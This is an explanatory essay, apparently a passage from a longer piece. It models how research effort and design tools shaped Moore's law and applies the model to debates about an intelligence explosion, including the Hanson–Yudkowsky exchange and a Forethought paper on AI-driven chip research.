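| Processor speed after 2004: growth fell from 52% to about 20% a year | The cost of designing an advanced chip rose at least ninefold in ten years |
| Chip generations since 2012: slower and costlier | TSMC expects to spend over $50 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 |

Research effort rose both when growth sped up and when it slowed down, so it can't alone explain the changes of pace. The first RISC processors are the only clear case of faster progress without a matching rise in staff and money, and their designers drew as much on older mainframe ideas as on simulation. No comparable figures exist for the yearly doubling before 1975, and research spending on AI chips is hard to separate from the boom in sales.

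### Why different explanations produce the same curve

A simple model, based on one that Bloom and colleagues use, shows what the data can and can't settle:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *S* · *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is chip capability, such as the number of transistors on a processor compared with 1971, and *S* is research effort. The constant *θ* is the growth that one unit of effort produced at the start. The exponent *β* measures how quickly progress becomes harder as chips improve.

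Growth stays constant only if effort rises fast enough to offset the added difficulty, so *S* must grow *β* times as fast as *A*. Since effort grew by 6.7% a year and transistor counts by 35%, *β* is 6.7 / 35, or about 0.2. Each doubling therefore takes about 15% more effort than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). Had effort stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown only about 1,000-fold by 2014, and by then a doubling would have taken eight years.

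Bloom and colleagues estimate a *β* of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and conclude that returns diminish much less for chips. But the size of *β* depends on the unit used to measure progress. Transistor density rises with the square of the fineness of the lines, so using fineness instead of density would halve the measured growth rate and double *β*, with no change in the work required.

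Now suppose that better chips also improve the tools, multiplying each researcher's output by *A*^*φ*. Let *δ* be the underlying difficulty, or how quickly progress would become harder if the tools never improved. The model becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *S* · *A*^*φ* · *A*^(−*δ*) = *θ* · *S* · *A*^(−(*δ* − *φ*))

The measured *β* is therefore *δ* − *φ*, the underlying difficulty minus the help from tools. Data on growth and effort determine only this difference. The table gives three combinations of *δ* and *φ* that fit the history equally well.

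| Help from tools (*φ*) | Underlying difficulty (*δ*) | Gain in output per researcher from tools, 1971–2014 | Rise in effort needed with 1971 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | None | 18-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 4-fold | 80-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1,700-fold | 31,000-fold |

Transistor counts double every two years and actual effort rises 18-fold in every row, from the first, where tools are useless, to the last, where the industry could not have kept going without them.

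With a constant staff, growth accelerates if *φ* is greater than *δ*, stays steady if the two are equal, and slows if *φ* is smaller. All the measures of effort give a positive *β*, so on average the tools did not improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. This conclusion would fail only if the added research had contributed almost nothing.

Unlike steady improvement in tools, a single new tool that doubled every researcher's output would double the growth rate at once. Chips would then reach the harder problems sooner, and if research effort kept rising as before, half of the extra growth would be gone after about six years. Capability would eventually be about 32 times what it would have been without the tool. Transistor counts show no such burst after Intel adopted automatic layout and logic synthesis in the 1980s, but those tools sped up only part of the research.

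### Moore's law in arguments about self-improving machines

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could build an even better one, which could do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Moore's law is an obvious test case, because computers already help to design computers.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea on a blog in late 2008. In one post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky answered the claim that Moore's law was already a feedback loop of this kind. He guessed that chips would double in power every 19 months instead of every 18 if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and every 17 months if they received some from 2018.

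At 18 months per doubling, computers improve about 100-fold in ten years. If a 100-fold improvement in the engineers' computers raises the growth rate by a factor of 18/17, then *φ* is ln(18/17) / ln(100), or 0.012. Better computers would then have raised researchers' output by only about 20% between 1971 and 2014. Yudkowsky also thought that a tenfold speedup, which would make *φ* 0.5, was far too high a guess. He did not work at Intel and had no data from it, so *φ* could still be anywhere between 0.012 and 0.5.

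One reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 computers. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, at a small cost relative to its income. Intel ran simulations on idle workstations in the 1990s, which suggests that its engineers were short of computing power and gives the objection some support. Another reader thought that the real bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably. If so, faster computers would help only as far as they sped up work on manufacturing.

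Robin Hanson pointed out that several factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. In the model, a loop like the one Flamm describes, in which cheaper computers make chip engineering cheaper, only requires *φ* to be above zero. Growth accelerates with a constant staff only if *φ* also exceeds *δ*.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that Moore's law depends on how quickly engineers work through increasingly difficult problems. If the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, better chips would make them work faster. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, so the total time would approach 36 months. He did not trust these numbers but did expect growth to speed up.

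His calculation assumes that a fixed group of engineers can keep growth steady, which means that *β* is zero. With a *β* of 0.2, each doubling would take 43% less time than the last instead of 50%, and the total would be about 42 months instead of 36. The 18-fold rise in effort therefore does little to weaken this argument. The argument depends far more on whether faster thinking alone would speed up the research, since engineers also have to build machines and test wafers.

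Hanson distrusted explanations that rely on quantities nobody has measured, such as the difficulty of the next chip. He wanted new concepts to prove useful on familiar problems first, and preferred to extend well-measured trends. The model supports his caution, because the underlying difficulty can't be inferred from growth and effort alone. But it also shows that extending the trend is risky, since a trend produced by human engineers might not continue if something else does the engineering.

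Yudkowsky also suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to match the pace the industry expected. If companies hired as many people as the shared roadmap required, a better tool would have let them hire fewer people instead of speeding up growth. Even a very useful tool might then have no visible effect on transistor counts.

Other writers have read the same curve in opposite ways. In a footnote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers Moore's law as an example of increasing returns. The example works only if a fixed team with a fixed budget produced the doublings, but *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes, as Bostrom did, that resources were rising. Princeton's CITP Blog uses Moore's law as the best historical analogy for growth that stays exponential, and points out that a savings account paying 1% also grows exponentially without exploding.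 But Moore's law comes from a period when people did the research, and their number did not grow in proportion to computing power.

That difference is central to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025), which considers AI systems that do all the intellectual work of designing chips and chipmaking equipment. Better chips would let more of these systems run, so research effort would grow along with capability. If *S* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1 − *β*), and growth accelerates whenever *β* is below 1. Historically, each doubling of research inputs led to about five doublings in computation per dollar, which matches a *β* of 0.2. Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 65% that this loop alone would accelerate growth.

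They give several reasons why the returns could be lower than five. AI would supply only the intellectual work, but research also needs laboratories and test wafers. If each input counts in proportion to its cost and intellectual work makes up half, then doubling that work alone yields two and a half doublings rather than five. If the share is under a fifth, the yield falls below one, which is too low for acceleration. Physical experiments could be a serious constraint, since engineers made much of their progress in lithography by trial and error. Approaching physical limits would reduce the returns further, and factories would need many months to replace existing chips with better ones.

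The historical average may also be too optimistic. Between 2009 and 2019, the price of a given amount of performance from Intel's processors halved every six or seven years. If research effort kept doubling about every ten years, each doubling of effort produced only about one and a half doublings in performance per dollar. The same calculation for AI chips gives four to six doublings, but part of that gain came from using shorter number formats, and few shorter formats remain.

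### Data that could separate the explanations

To measure how much tools help, researchers would have to hold difficulty constant. Engineer-hours per chip aren't enough, because each new chip is harder to design than the last. A better test would be to give similar teams the same circuit to design, some with old tools and some with new ones, and count the hours each team took to reach the same speed, area and number of errors. If computers 100 times as fast halved the hours, *φ* would be about 0.15 for that kind of work. If the same figure held for all chip research, the underlying difficulty would be about 0.35.

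The closest example so far is the Pentium's layout designers, who tripled their output. The people and the chip stayed the same, so harder problems can't have reduced the measured gain, but the gain covered only one stage of the work and came partly from training. Kahng and colleagues' comparison of layout programs also held the circuit constant, but it measured the quality of the finished chips rather than the labour saved.

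Such a test would also have to separate the effects of better software and faster computers. Teams could work on the same circuit using old software on new computers and new software on old ones. Only the gain from faster computers is a direct result of Moore's law. People wrote the better software, and some of it might have worked almost as well on older machines.

Company records could show whether computing power held engineers back. Yudkowsky suggested comparing what Intel spent on computing with what it spent on salaries and factories. If computing was a small share of spending, that would suggest it was not the main constraint, since Intel could easily have bought more. Records of how long simulations waited for a free machine would be better evidence.

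The records would need to cover every stage of a project, because a team can save hours on layout and then spend them on verification. Consultants have already collected data on more than a thousand chip projects. If the data also include the tools and computers each team used, they could show whether teams with better equipment finished comparable chips with less work.
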